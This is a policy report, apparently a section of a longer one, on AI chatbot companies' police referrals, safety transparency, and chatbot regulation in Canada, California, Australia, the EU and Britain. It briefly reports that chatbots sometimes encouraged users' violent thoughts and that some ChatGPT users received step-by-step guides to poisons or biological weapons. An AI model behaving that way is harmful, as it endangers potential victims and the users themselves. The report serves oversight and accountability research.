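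| Police response | Police may look for the user, visit, make an arrest or do nothing | Outcomes, including unknown ones |

OpenAI had outlined this process in 2025, when Gizmodo reported that human reviewers could alert police to an imminent threat to others. The April post added detail but no figures. Harrison Dupré, a journalist at Futurism, called its contents "a series of unobjectionable commitments".

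A ban and a referral to police are separate decisions, so a report should give the number of reviewed users who were banned, referred, both or neither. Suppose OpenAI's staff review 10,000 users in a quarter, ban 3,000 of them for violence and refer 200 of those to police. If the report gave only the number of referrals, readers worried about surveillance couldn't tell that staff had read the chats of 9,800 people without finding a reason to call the police, and readers worried about attacks couldn't tell that OpenAI had banned 2,800 people for violence without telling the police.

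### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a teacher at a school before killing herself. Around two dozen other people were injured.

Later that month, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without referring her to police. An automated system had detected the account, and staff then considered both a ban and a referral. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

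She got around the ban by opening a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. Futurism objected that OpenAI kept calling the deactivation a "ban" even though she had quickly returned. A transparency report would have counted her first account among the bans without showing that she was still using ChatGPT. A company should therefore publish how many banned users it later found on new accounts and how long those accounts had been active. It could estimate how many it misses by having testers try to return after a ban.

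Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that 30 people who were present at the shooting filed further complaints in September. The complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that team was involved in the decision, and denied that political or public relations factors played a part.

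Outsiders can't use the conversations to settle this dispute because few details of them are public. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that, by March, OpenAI had not shared their contents with the Canadian government. But a company could regularly publish how often its investigators recommended a referral and how often someone more senior refused. If investigators recommended 230 referrals in a quarter and the company made 200, it should explain why it refused the other 30.

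It is also uncertain whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. According to CBS News' *OpenAI sued by families of school shooting victims in Canada's Tumbler Ridge*, police had previously held the attacker under British Columbia's Mental Health Act, and the lawsuits allege that authorities had temporarily removed guns from her home. One more warning might have changed nothing, or police who knew that history might have taken her conversations about gun violence more seriously than OpenAI's staff, who could see only the chats.

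Altman apologized to the town in April for not alerting police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", as DW reported.

### How the referral criteria changed

O'Leary wrote in February that OpenAI had revised its criteria "several months ago" with advice from mental health, behavioral and law enforcement experts. The company could now refer a user to police even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new protocol, she wrote, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025.

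The April post repeats the test of "imminent and credible risk" and the more flexible approach to target, means and timing, but this wording doesn't show where the threshold lies. The shooting took place eight months after the ban, so at the time of the June conversations the attack was not imminent in the ordinary sense. If OpenAI would refer the same account today, it must either give "imminent" a broader meaning or see a more immediate danger in those conversations than it saw in 2025. Readers would learn more from a few anonymized cases just above and just below the threshold than from the definition.

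OpenAI could also measure the effect of the change by applying the new criteria to old cases. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in March that Altman had agreed to do this and to report any qualifying cases to the RCMP. When BetaKit asked about the meeting, OpenAI's spokesperson did not specifically confirm that commitment. OpenAI does not appear to have published any result. Suppose it reviewed 500 Canadian cases that it had previously decided not to refer. If 5 now met the threshold, readers could see that the new criteria were only slightly broader, whereas 100 would show that OpenAI had substantially changed its policy.

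O'Leary's letter suggests that OpenAI began revising its criteria before the shooting. If the company had then reviewed earlier bans, it might have found the June account and referred it in time, depending on when the new criteria took effect. The letter does not give that date.

### The October 2026 figure

On October 30, OpenAI wrote that it had "made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026" and that referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company left out the countries and agencies that received the referrals, the kinds of threat, any arrests or charges, the total for an earlier quarter, and the number of users or conversations behind the figure.

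The simplest addition would be the number of referrals in a quarter before OpenAI changed its criteria. A rise from 20 to 200 would reflect a major change in policy, in use or in the number of dangerous users, while a rise from 190 to 200 would mean that very little had changed.

With 900 million weekly users, roughly the number in February, 200 referrals over the quarter would be about one for every 4.5 million users. Nobody outside the company can compare this seemingly low rate with the number of users who made credible threats.

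OpenAI reports in much more detail on the requests it receives from governments. For July to December 2025, OpenAI gives these figures:

| Type of request | Received | Led to disclosure of data | Accounts affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without message content | 224 | 146 | 307 |
| With message content | 75 | 62 | 84 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 1 |

OpenAI received 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. The company is making more than 200 referrals to police a quarter, about 14 times that rate. Most urgent contact between OpenAI and police therefore probably begins with OpenAI, but the page has no figure for these referrals. The company could add a similar table showing how many referrals it sent, how many included message content, and how many people were involved.

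OpenAI should count the users it refers to police rather than the reports it sends, because it might send a first report and two updates about the same user, or notify two agencies about them.

### The planned Community Safety Report

In the October post, OpenAI promises a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the report will describe how OpenAI teaches its systems to spot safety problems, look into them and act on them. It will also include anonymized examples and "relevant data".

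OpenAI did not say which figures it will publish. As Rijo points out, it promised to share "meaningful findings", which lets the company decide what is meaningful. For example, it could keep the promise by publishing 210 referrals and three successful interventions while leaving out any mistakes.

In the same post, OpenAI announced several changes that will affect the numbers. When a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone, ChatGPT will be able to end the chat automatically. If this happens several times, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. ChatGPT will also respond more cautiously when recent chats contain warning signs. It will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and give teenagers less practical information about weapons. OpenAI said it would start introducing these safeguards in the following weeks, so the first report will cover some months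 before the changes and some after.

Ending chats could reduce referrals to police by calming some users or stopping them from planning an attack with ChatGPT's help. It could also reduce referrals by cutting off a conversation before the user reveals enough for reviewers to recognize the danger. To help readers tell which is happening, OpenAI should publish monthly figures for chats ended, accounts paused and users referred, along with the date each safeguard took effect. It should also publish how many users were referred after ChatGPT ended their chats, and how many chats reviewers thought it had ended by mistake.

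Reports should also disclose how often restrictions affect harmless uses. According to Constantin, users can still ask how mass attacks affected victims and communities, and how to spot warning signs. But the limits on detail apply whatever the user's reason, so they will also affect historians. Teenagers will get less information even if they show no sign of violent intent, and adults whom OpenAI's age prediction mistakes for teenagers will have to prove their age. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI didn't say how often that mistake occurs.

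Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and it is working on similar alerts for account pauses. Transparency reports should count these alerts separately from police referrals, because parents and police can respond to the information in very different ways.

### Two cases that OpenAI cites

OpenAI linked to two news stories to support its claim about disrupting plots. One is about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. Police accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Police arrested him on June 19, a day before he allegedly meant to act, according to Bahia Notícias' *Pai é preso após usar ChatGPT para planejar assassinato do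 próprio filho*.

Brazilian authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him on August 13 with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt. Rijo reports that the lawyer also argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. Diniz (2026) reports in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* that experts question how far such messages can serve as evidence and stress the need to examine the complete conversation.

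The replies could matter a great deal, because the man's messages would look different in context if ChatGPT had proposed the details and he had merely gone along with them, or if he had asked for help writing a story. Moore and colleagues found that chatbots sometimes encouraged users' violent thoughts in the chat logs they studied. A company should publish how many of its referrals included both sides of the conversation, and explain why the others did not.

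The case also shows how an outcome can change. In June, OpenAI could have counted it as an arrest that might have saved a child. In August, the man was free but still under restrictions. A conviction would be strong evidence that the referral was justified, but if prosecutors drop the case, he may have spent 54 days in custody because of something he never intended to do. A six-monthly report will come out before many such cases end, so each edition should update the outcomes of earlier referrals.

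The other story concerns a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida, which appears to be the one described in Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. In March, a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and recorded details such as places she often went. Police arrested him after OpenAI reported him. He received eight years of probation and two years of electronic monitoring.

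Readers can learn little about the 200 referrals from either case. OpenAI must have reported the Brazilian man before his arrest on June 19, so he can't be one of the people it referred between July and September. The Florida conversation took place in March. In both cases the user apparently named a victim and a time, so OpenAI might well have referred both users under its old criteria. The cases are evidence that referrals can lead police to people who make specific threats, but they provide no evidence about the less explicit cases that the new criteria were meant to catch.

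If OpenAI published referrals by country, the Brazilian case could appear under the United States, because it went through the FBI, or under Brazil, where the user and his son lived. A breakdown by the user's location would be more useful, with a separate count of referrals that passed through a foreign agency. OpenAI has promised Canada a direct point of contact with Canadian police, so referrals may reach the right police force faster in some countries than in others.

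### What other companies publish

Anthropic's Transparency Hub has no figure for threats of violence that Anthropic referred to police. Google, Meta and OpenAI had published no incident data for their chatbots when the McGill team checked in June 2026. OpenAI's October figure is only one number, but it is more than any of these companies had given readers a few months earlier.

Google's counts of government requests for user data don't show how often it refers users to police, because they cover only cases in which an agency approached the company. A company that referred 1,000 users to police in a year but received no government requests could correctly report a count of zero.

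A company should publish its policy alongside its figures and state which threats the policy covers. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, and that some had received step-by-step guides. OpenAI suspended the accounts but reported none of them to the authorities, and the law did not require it to. Some of those users may have been students or curious. A reader who sees only a figure such as "200 referrals" can't tell whether OpenAI would now refer someone who made such a request.

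### Should companies refer more users?

One argument for more referrals is that a mistaken police visit is usually less serious than a school shooting. Police can also check facts that a company can't, such as whether a user owns a gun or has threatened someone before. The company sees only the conversation, so it has reason to refer cases it is unsure about.

A company's commercial interests may also make it hesitate to tell police that its product discussed an attack with a user. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits allege that OpenAI hesitated for this reason, which the company denies. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that only people who profit from the technology examine the safety systems.

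Fear of lawsuits could also lead a cautious company to refer more people to police, even if the extra referrals rarely uncovered a real threat. OpenAI has faced 37 lawsuits over one person it did not refer. People whom a company wrongly reports may never find out why police came, and are less likely to sue.

Privacy is the most general objection. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that people would not want Google to monitor their emails and report on them, and that he sees little difference between that and monitoring a chatbot. Amber Mac, a Canadian technology commentator, replied that chatbots are different because companies design them to be agreeable and persuasive. That is a good reason to hold a company responsible for what its chatbot writes, but a weaker reason to send the user's words to the police, since the company can correct a dangerous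 reply without reporting anyone.

False alarms are likely because violent language is much more common than violence. People write thrillers, describe revenge fantasies after a divorce, and ask about shootings in the news. Reviewers will catch many of these false alarms, but a mistake can put someone in jail for weeks, as the Brazilian case shows.

More referrals could also deter people from seeking help. A new mother with unwanted thoughts of hurting her baby may be in no danger of acting on them, but she may not tell a chatbot if she thinks police will come. If she would otherwise have followed its advice to see a doctor, a policy meant to protect the child leaves both mother and child worse off. This effect is hard to measure because a person who says nothing leaves no record. Companies could survey users about what they avoid discussing, and repeat the survey after the policy changes.

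### Figures that would help decide

Both sides make claims that companies could test with their own records.

| Figure | What it would help establish |
|---|---|
| Users flagged and users reviewed, with the share reviewed within 24 hours | Whether dangerous cases wait unread, and how many people lose privacy for each referral |
| Recommended and actual referrals, under each version of the criteria | Whether the threshold changed, and how often managers overruled investigators |
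| Time from flag to referral, including the slowest tenth | Whether police could have acted in time |
| Outcomes, including unknown ones | How many referrals were false alarms |
| Serious attacks by users the company had flagged but not referred | How many dangerous people the process missed |
| Appeals against bans for violence, and reversals | How often reviewers misread a conversation |

The outcomes of the additional referrals matter most. Suppose a company refers 50 cases a quarter to police, who find evidence of a serious threat in 20 of them. The company then broadens its criteria and refers 200 cases a quarter.

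| | Serious threats among 200 referrals | Serious threats among the extra 150 | Extra referrals per additional threat found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change works well | 70 | 50 | 3 |
| The change works badly | 25 | 5 | 30 |

In the first case, most people would probably support the new criteria. In the second, the company would send police to 29 people who posed no serious threat for each additional person who did. Knowing this, some people would still accept it to prevent a shooting. If the company published only the total, readers could not tell the two cases apart.

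The outcomes of police referrals are difficult to classify. If police visit someone and no attack follows, they may have prevented one, or there may never have been any danger. An arrest does not prove there was a danger either, because police may have made it based only on the chat. Evidence from outside the conversation, such as a weapon, a written plan or threats to the victim, would be stronger. The report should count cases with such evidence separately from arrests and convictions.

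Police may also never tell the company what happened. Suppose they reply about 40 of 200 referrals and confirm a serious threat in 30. The company could advertise that 75% of its referrals were justified, but 160 outcomes are unknown, so the true share could be anywhere from 15% to 95%. The company should publish the number of referrals, replies and confirmed threats, and ask agencies to agree in advance to return a short form on each case. OpenAI's direct contacts with Canadian police would be a good place to start.

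A company can count missed cases more easily when an attack becomes news, because it can search for the attacker's account. For each attacker it identifies this way, it should state how far the case got: no flag, a dismissed flag, a ban without a referral, or a referral that did not prevent the attack. The Tumbler Ridge attacker would count as a ban without a referral, with a note about the second account. The count will be incomplete, since some attackers use accounts that the company can't link to them.

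Appeals provide only limited evidence about referrals. OpenAI lets users appeal enforcement decisions such as bans, but a user may not know about a referral, and reversing a ban does not undo a police visit. If the company reverses a ban after referring the user to police, it should tell the police about the reversal and publish how often this happens. Amazon did something similar when it retracted its mistaken CSAM reports.

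Companies have good reason to keep the classifier's settings and the exact warning phrases secret, because those details could help dangerous users avoid detection. But the number of referrals and the time they took would not help anyone hide a plan. A more serious concern is that readers could identify someone from a small number, such as a single referral in a small country. To reduce that risk, the company can combine small countries into regions and leave out details of individual cases. OpenAI's report on government requests already includes a row in which it disclosed data from one account.

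## Public reports, regulator filings and independent audits

Some facts about how a company handles dangerous conversations are too sensitive for a public report. Disclosing a single police referral in a small country could identify the user, and publishing a prompt that still gets past a filter for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) would help offenders. The company can instead give such facts to someone who will keep them confidential. California has passed a law on who should receive which information, Canada's parliament is considering one, and Australia's online safety regulator has used existing powers to demand answers from four companion chatbot companies.

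### Three levels of disclosure

A company can disclose a fact to:

- the public, in a report that anyone can read
- a regulator, meaning a government body that can demand more information and penalize the company
- an auditor or vetted researcher, who examines the company's own records and agrees to keep them confidential

Auditors check whether the company follows a rule or whether its figures are correct, while researchers choose their own questions.

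Companies should disclose information publicly by default, because a school choosing a chatbot can't use information that only a regulator can see. A company should withhold a fact from the public only for a specific reason, such as a risk that readers could identify a user or get around a safeguard. It should still give that fact to whoever can act on it.

| Subject | Public | Regulator | Auditor or vetted researcher |
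|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rates | The rates, their 95% intervals and the method | Results for groups too small to publish | The sampled conversations, without names, and the reviewers' labels |
| Safety tests | Scores, pass standard and number of scenarios | Serious weaknesses that the company has not yet fixed | The exact test cases |
| Police referrals | Totals by region, and outcomes | Totals by country and agency | A sample of case files, including users the company did not refer |
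| Deaths and serious injuries | Number of known cases | A prompt report on each case | The full conversation, where the law allows it |
| Staff | Number of reviewers, and the languages they cover | Backlogs that leave urgent cases unread | Records of workloads and waiting times |

Auditors are especially useful for checking failure rates. Suppose a company samples 5,000 conversations with suicidal users and reports that the chatbot replied badly in 2% of them. An auditor could pick 500 of the 5,000 at random and have clinicians regrade them. If the company is right, the clinicians should find about 10 bad replies. If they find 40, either the company made a mistake or its standard is much more lenient than theirs. The public can't do this check without reading strangers' conversations, and an auditor who reads only the company's policies would miss the problem.

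### Canada's digital safety plans

The Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (Bill C-34, 2026) would cover social media and chatbots in one statute. Each operator would have to publish a "digital safety plan" and submit it to a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. Despite the name, the plan would mostly describe what the operator has already done. The Government of Canada's official summary, *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, calls the plans transparency reports.

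The bill covers publicly available chatbots that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship, if they have more than a certain number of users, which regulations will set, or if the government designates them. The law firm BLG lists the contents of each kind of plan in *Canada moves to regulate online safety* (2026).

| Subject of the plan | Social media | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Main risk | Harmful content that users see on the service | Harmful content from the chatbot, and harmful behavior such as posing as a doctor |
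| Crisis intervention | Not listed | Listed |
| Content moderation data | Listed | Not listed |
| Summary of findings about harmful content or serious risks | Listed | Not listed |
| Tools for flagging harm | Listed | Listed |
| Protection of children, staff and automated resources, and how the operator notifies police | Listed | Listed |

Most items in the chatbot column are about the operator's measures, and none clearly calls for a failure rate. But the list may be incomplete, because DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, writes that every operator's plan must include a risk assessment.

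The bill's requirements for social media companies are more precise. They must assess how well their safety measures work, "both individually and collectively", and describe the indicators they use. A similar assessment would be valuable for chatbots, because it would separate the model's own failure rate from that of the model with its filters. But companies choose the indicators themselves, so a platform could choose its proactive rate, which doesn't show how many harmful posts it misses. The bill lets regulations require more information, so the government could still prescribe better indicators.

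Every plan would have to describe the operator's process for notifying police, but BLG's list does not include the number of notifications. Unless regulations require that number, OpenAI could keep choosing when to announce how many Canadian referrals it has made.

Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* notes that the bill would not require operators to search for harmful content, although regulations may require tools that stop users from uploading CSAM. A company that searches less will find less, as with CSAM reports in the United States, so its plan could look better than a more careful competitor's.

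#### Crisis duties and the meaning of "adequate"

Chatbot operators would have to intervene in a crisis, such as when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intent to harm others. They would have to publish guidelines explaining their approach and provide a contact person who can help users with harmful content. Users could report harmful replies and failures to respond to a risk of suicide or serious violence, and the operator would have to acknowledge each report. When the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested OpenAI's European complaint form, 19 of its 20 reports went unanswered, which the acknowledgment requirement would presumably forbid.

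The bill requires "adequate" measures against harmful content and behavior, but does not say how the Commission should judge adequacy for chatbots. In *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, the pseudonymous writer arcanistzed contrasts this with the rules for social media, under which the Commission must weigh how well the measures work, whether they discriminate, how big the service is, and what the operator has the money and skill to do. The writer proposes similar factors for chatbots, along with the risk of wrongly interrupting harmless conversations and how much control the operator has over the underlying model.

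The crisis duty is just as open-ended. The bill's summary calls for "measures to ensure intervention in crisis situations", and BLG expects regulations to set the standards for how chatbots must behave. Until then, one operator could count a hotline notice as an intervention while another counts only contact with a trained person. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, said more broadly in The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) that the bill's effectiveness depends on how the government works out the details.

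#### Penalties and progress in parliament

The Commission could impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater. Fines for offenses could reach C$20 million or 5%. An operator with C$40 billion in annual revenue could face a penalty of up to C$1.2 billion or a fine of up to C$2 billion. An operator with C$2 million in annual revenue could face a penalty of up to five times that amount, though the Commission would consider the nature of the violation and the operator's record.

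The government introduced the bill on June 10, 2026. By December 5, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The responsible minister, Marc Miller, says he is open to changes, and the government has enough votes to accept or reject them.

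Two witnesses proposed changes to the plans. Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary wants the bill to name subjects that every plan must address, including addictive design and "interactive safeguards". Matt Hatfield, who runs the digital rights group OpenMedia, wants companies to assess how their safety measures affect users' privacy and expression (Schuler, *OpenMedia to CHPC*). For chatbots, the assessment could count the conversations a company ended by mistake and the harmless requests it refused. Without those figures, a company could improve its safety results by refusing to discuss difficult subjects.

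The first plans are probably years away. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, quotes a Conservative member of parliament who said the government estimates that appointing the regulator and issuing rules or guidance would take 12 to 18 months or more. If the bill passed in spring 2027, operators might not have to publish anything before the middle of 2028.

### California's child safety audits

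SB 1119, or Adam's Law, became law in California in September 2026. According to the California Legislature, the Assembly passed it on August 31, three days after the last amendments. Summaries from earlier in the year can therefore be wrong about it. The final text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, differs from earlier versions on several important points:

| | Earlier versions | Final law |
|---|---|---|
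| Risk assessment | Every year | Before the release of each new or substantially modified chatbot |
| What the attorney general receives | The full audit report, from the auditor | A summary, from the operator |
| Access to other full reports | Not needed | On request, "for cause" |
| What the public receives | An annual report by the attorney general on the audits | The operator's own high-level summary of each audit |

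An earlier version would also have had the attorney general set up a process for qualified researchers. The final law has no such process.

#### The assessment before release

From July 1, 2027, an operator that lets children use a companion chatbot must assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially modified version. It must summarize in writing its test results for each kind of harm the law covers, including physical harm and severe psychological harm. It must also describe its method and name the public benchmarks and experts it consulted. An operator that uses only public benchmarks must explain why it ran no other tests. This is a good rule because developers can train their models on public tests.

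The operator must then take reasonable measures against the risks it found, but the law sets no minimum number of test conversations and does not require multi-turn tests. It also does not require the operator to publish the assessment or send it to anyone. The public gets a "child safety policy" with a high-level description of the chatbot's safeguards. An operator whose chatbot failed 2% of self-harm tests could publish the same description as one whose chatbot failed 40%.

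#### The audit

An auditor can see the assessment. An operator whose chatbot is already available must have an independent audit done by January 1, 2029, and another every two years. An operator that first releases a companion chatbot after that date must have the audit done before the release. The operator also needs a new audit before releasing a substantial modification if its own assessment shows that the modification is riskier for children, so the operator decides whether that extra audit is necessary.

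The operator must give the auditor all documents reasonably necessary for the audit, but it can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises. The auditor reports whether the operator has adopted and followed policies that comply with the law, and describes the tests the operator ran on its safeguards. The audit mainly checks procedures. The law does not require the auditor to run new conversations or recalculate a failure rate, so an operator could pass without anyone outside the company knowing how often its chatbot encourages suicidal children to harm themselves.

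Within 30 business days of receiving the audit, the operator must send the attorney general a summary. It must also post a less detailed summary on its website within 90 days of receiving the audit. The full report stays confidential even after the attorney general obtains it, and the operator may remove trade secrets and private details before handing it over.

The operator therefore writes both summaries that outsiders normally see. An officer must confirm that the summary for the attorney general is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury. The law has two versions of the audit rules, depending on whether another bill, AB 1405, takes effect by January 1, 2027. If it doesn't, the lead auditor must certify the full report under penalty of perjury, must have no financial interest in the operator, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. The other version omits these rules, presumably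 because AB 1405 has its own rules for auditors.

The attorney general needs a reason to request the full report, but the evidence for that reason may be in the report itself. The summary reduces this problem because it must cover any material deviations from the law that the auditor found. The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), proposed in January, would have avoided the problem by requiring companies to submit audit reports to the state.

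Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Families can sue if a child suffers actual harm because the operator lacked certain protections, such as a crisis protocol, but they cannot sue over a skipped assessment or audit. When an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years, which would let investigators examine what the chatbot wrote. The law does not require the operator to publish how many such cases it knows of.

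### Australia's compulsory questions

Australia's eSafety Commissioner can order a company to answer questions about its safety measures, and can publish the results. In October 2025, the Commissioner sent such orders to four companion chatbot providers, Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI. The Commissioner asked how, from July to September 2025, they checked users' ages, enforced their rules, tested their models, and filtered training data, prompts and replies. The Commissioner also asked how many people worked on safety.

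eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* contains these answers, among others. Its category of child sexual exploitation and abuse is broader than the American definition of CSAM and includes text.

| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed users to help when it detected self-harm in a prompt | Yes | No | No | No |
| Checked prompts for self-harm | On all models | On some models | On half of its models | No |
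| Reported child abuse material to police or NCMEC | Known material, but not new material in prompts | Did not state that it did | Did not state that it did | Yes, for images in prompts |
| Staff responsible for safety | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Confirmed reports about self-harm | 642 | 28 | 2 | No rule against it |
| Confirmed reports about child abuse material | 1,527 | 8 | 2 | 47 |

Most of these facts would not have appeared in a voluntary report. Nomi had seven employees, none of them dedicated to safety. When a user repeatedly tried to generate child abuse material, Nomi suspended the account for seven days. Chub AI did not detect self-harm in prompts and ran no checks on its models' replies. It relied instead on choosing models it thought less likely to produce adult content.

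The confirmed reports are hard to compare. Each company counted only reports, mostly from users, that it agreed described a breach of its own rules. Chub AI's rules didn't specifically mention self-harm, so it had no self-harm breaches to count. "Trusted flaggers" rather than ordinary users sent all 47 of its reports about child abuse material. Nomi's two reports could mean that its users rarely had bad experiences or that they rarely complained. Character.AI's 642 may mostly reflect a larger number of users and an easier way to report.

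#### Unverified and conflicting answers

eSafety did not test the companies' claims, and some of its findings conflict. It lists Chai among the companies that did not direct users to help after detecting self-harm. But Chai stated that it passed such messages to a different model, which provided "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". Either Chai's statement was inaccurate, or the two passages describe different practices. A tester with an account could have checked what a user received in a few minutes.

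eSafety also gives two incompatible figures for Nomi's checks on replies. In one passage, Nomi had no tool to detect self-harm on 17% of its models. In another, it had such a tool on 17% and none on 83%. One of these figures is presumably a slip, but readers can't tell which, because eSafety published a summary of the companies' answers and not the answers themselves.

The regulator also asked how often each safety tool made mistakes. Chub AI had no error rates. Nomi no longer recorded them for some tools and did not know them for others. Chai rated its tools' error rates as high, medium or low. Character.AI said it measured prevalence, precision and recall as part of its monitoring, but eSafety didn't publish the results. This was a missed opportunity, because the company apparently had the numbers that readers need to interpret a count of flags.

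#### What the companies changed

Chub AI blocked Australian users on October 1, 2025, about two weeks before the formal notice. Before that, it had told Australians searching for certain characters that the law restricted some content and added, "Please use a VPN." The other three companies told eSafety about changes they had made or planned:

- Character.AI introduced age checks in Australia in early 2026 and stopped offering its chat feature to users under 18. It was also developing a way to detect distress.
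- Chai began redirecting some harmful prompts and improved its system for user reports. By March 8, 2026, Australians had to pay to chat with its characters.
- Nomi reported changes to its age checks and to its detection of self-harm and child abuse material. It also added a hidden instruction to reject both.

The notices may have prompted some of these changes, but so may Australia's new codes on age-restricted material, most of which took effect on March 9, 2026, the day after the date Chai gave. Companies can face penalties of up to A$49.5 million for each breach of the codes or related standards, which is a strong incentive to change even without a notice.

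The notices also covered only a small part of children's chatbot use. In eSafety's 2026 survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17, 79% had used an AI assistant or companion, but only 8% had used a companion. Asking the makers of the most popular general chatbots the same questions would have covered far more children. Repeating the questions every six months would have shown whether the companies kept their promises.

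### Chatbots under European and British law

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires all three levels of disclosure. Very large platforms and search engines must assess their risks every year, including risks to children and to users' mental well-being, and pay for an independent audit. They publish the assessment and audit report without the confidential parts, and give regulators the full versions. Vetted researchers can also apply for data.

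ChatGPT will have to meet these duties from January 2027 because the European Commission has designated it a very large search engine. It is unclear how far they will apply to a conversation about suicide in which ChatGPT does not run a search. A companion app with no search function and no public posts may escape these duties, however many users it has.

The EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also test them and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act does not require developers to publish how many reports they send.

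Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 mainly covers search engines and services where users see one another's content. A chatbot that searches several websites or lets users share characters can fall under the Act, while one that only holds private conversations may not. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. The regulator, Ofcom, can demand public transparency reports only from certain categories of service, so a chatbot could have safety duties without having to publish one.

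### What confidentiality protects

California's legislators wrote that they limited access to audit reports to protect companies' proprietary information. Some of this information deserves protection, because an audit may describe how a classifier works, and a competitor could copy it without paying for the research. Confidentiality may also make employees more willing to admit mistakes to an auditor. If every remark about a weakness could appear in a lawsuit, a company might choose an auditor who asks fewer questions.

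These reasons justify withholding an auditor's notes, the exact test cases and the design of the safeguards, but not the results. Investors accept a similar division in financial reporting, where a listed company publishes its accounts with the auditor's opinion and the auditor keeps the working papers private. Under SB 1119, the public sees neither the figures nor the auditor's own words. California could let auditors write the public summary and require it to include failure rates and any serious breach. Companies would still have reason to prefer lenient auditors, so a regulator could choose the auditor and bill the company.

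Secrecy can also leave a public mistake uncorrected. For six months, the public mistook Amazon's CSAM reports for evidence of a surge in AI-generated images. Amazon or NCMEC could have corrected this sooner by publishing what they knew about the reports.

A regulator that receives information confidentially also has to act on it. If 30 companies each send a 200-page audit every two years, its staff must read 3,000 pages a year, and they may miss the page that describes a dangerous fault. Researchers, journalists and parents can help find it if they can see the main results. For weaknesses the company has not yet fixed, a publication deadline, such as 90 days, works better than permanent secrecy.

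### Small operators and exemptions

Audits are more expensive for small companies relative to their revenue. A hypothetical $300,000 audit would cost 0.06% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 15% for one that earns $2 million. Until 2032, SB 1119 exempts operators from audits if they earned less than $500 million in the previous year. Exempt operators still have to assess risks before a release, but no independent auditor has to check the assessment.

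This exemption may apply to the companies that most need checking. eSafety describes all four companies in its inquiry as relatively small, and two of them had nobody dedicated to safety. Character.AI, one of the four, did far worse than Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 in the crisis conversations that IMDA and FAR.AI ran. Revenue also doesn't show how many people a product could harm, since a free app can have millions of users and earn very little. Canada's plan to use the number of users is better in this respect.

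Small operators could have a cheaper check than a full audit. An outside tester could run the same conversations on every companion chatbot, as the Stanford researchers did with 18 models, and regulators could charge each company according to its size. Because much of the work would apply to every product built on the same model, the developer could also share its test results with operators, and each operator would then test only the instructions and filters it had added. SB 1119 similarly allows a single audit to cover several comparable chatbots from one company.

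An operator can avoid most of SB 1119 by banning children. It then has to publish only a high-level description of how it checks users' ages, with no risk assessment or audit. Yet 5% of the children in eSafety's survey had used an AI companion or assistant app meant for adults. An operator that claims this exemption should have to publish how often its age checks wrongly classify children as adults.

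Industry groups also object to broad definitions of a covered chatbot, as the California Broadband & Video Association did when it opposed California's PAUSE Act. Some limits are sensible, since a customer service bot that tracks parcels doesn't need clinicians to review its replies. SB 1119 leaves out chatbots that an employer offers only to its staff or that a university offers only for education. Canada would let regulations exempt systems that serve only a specified purpose.

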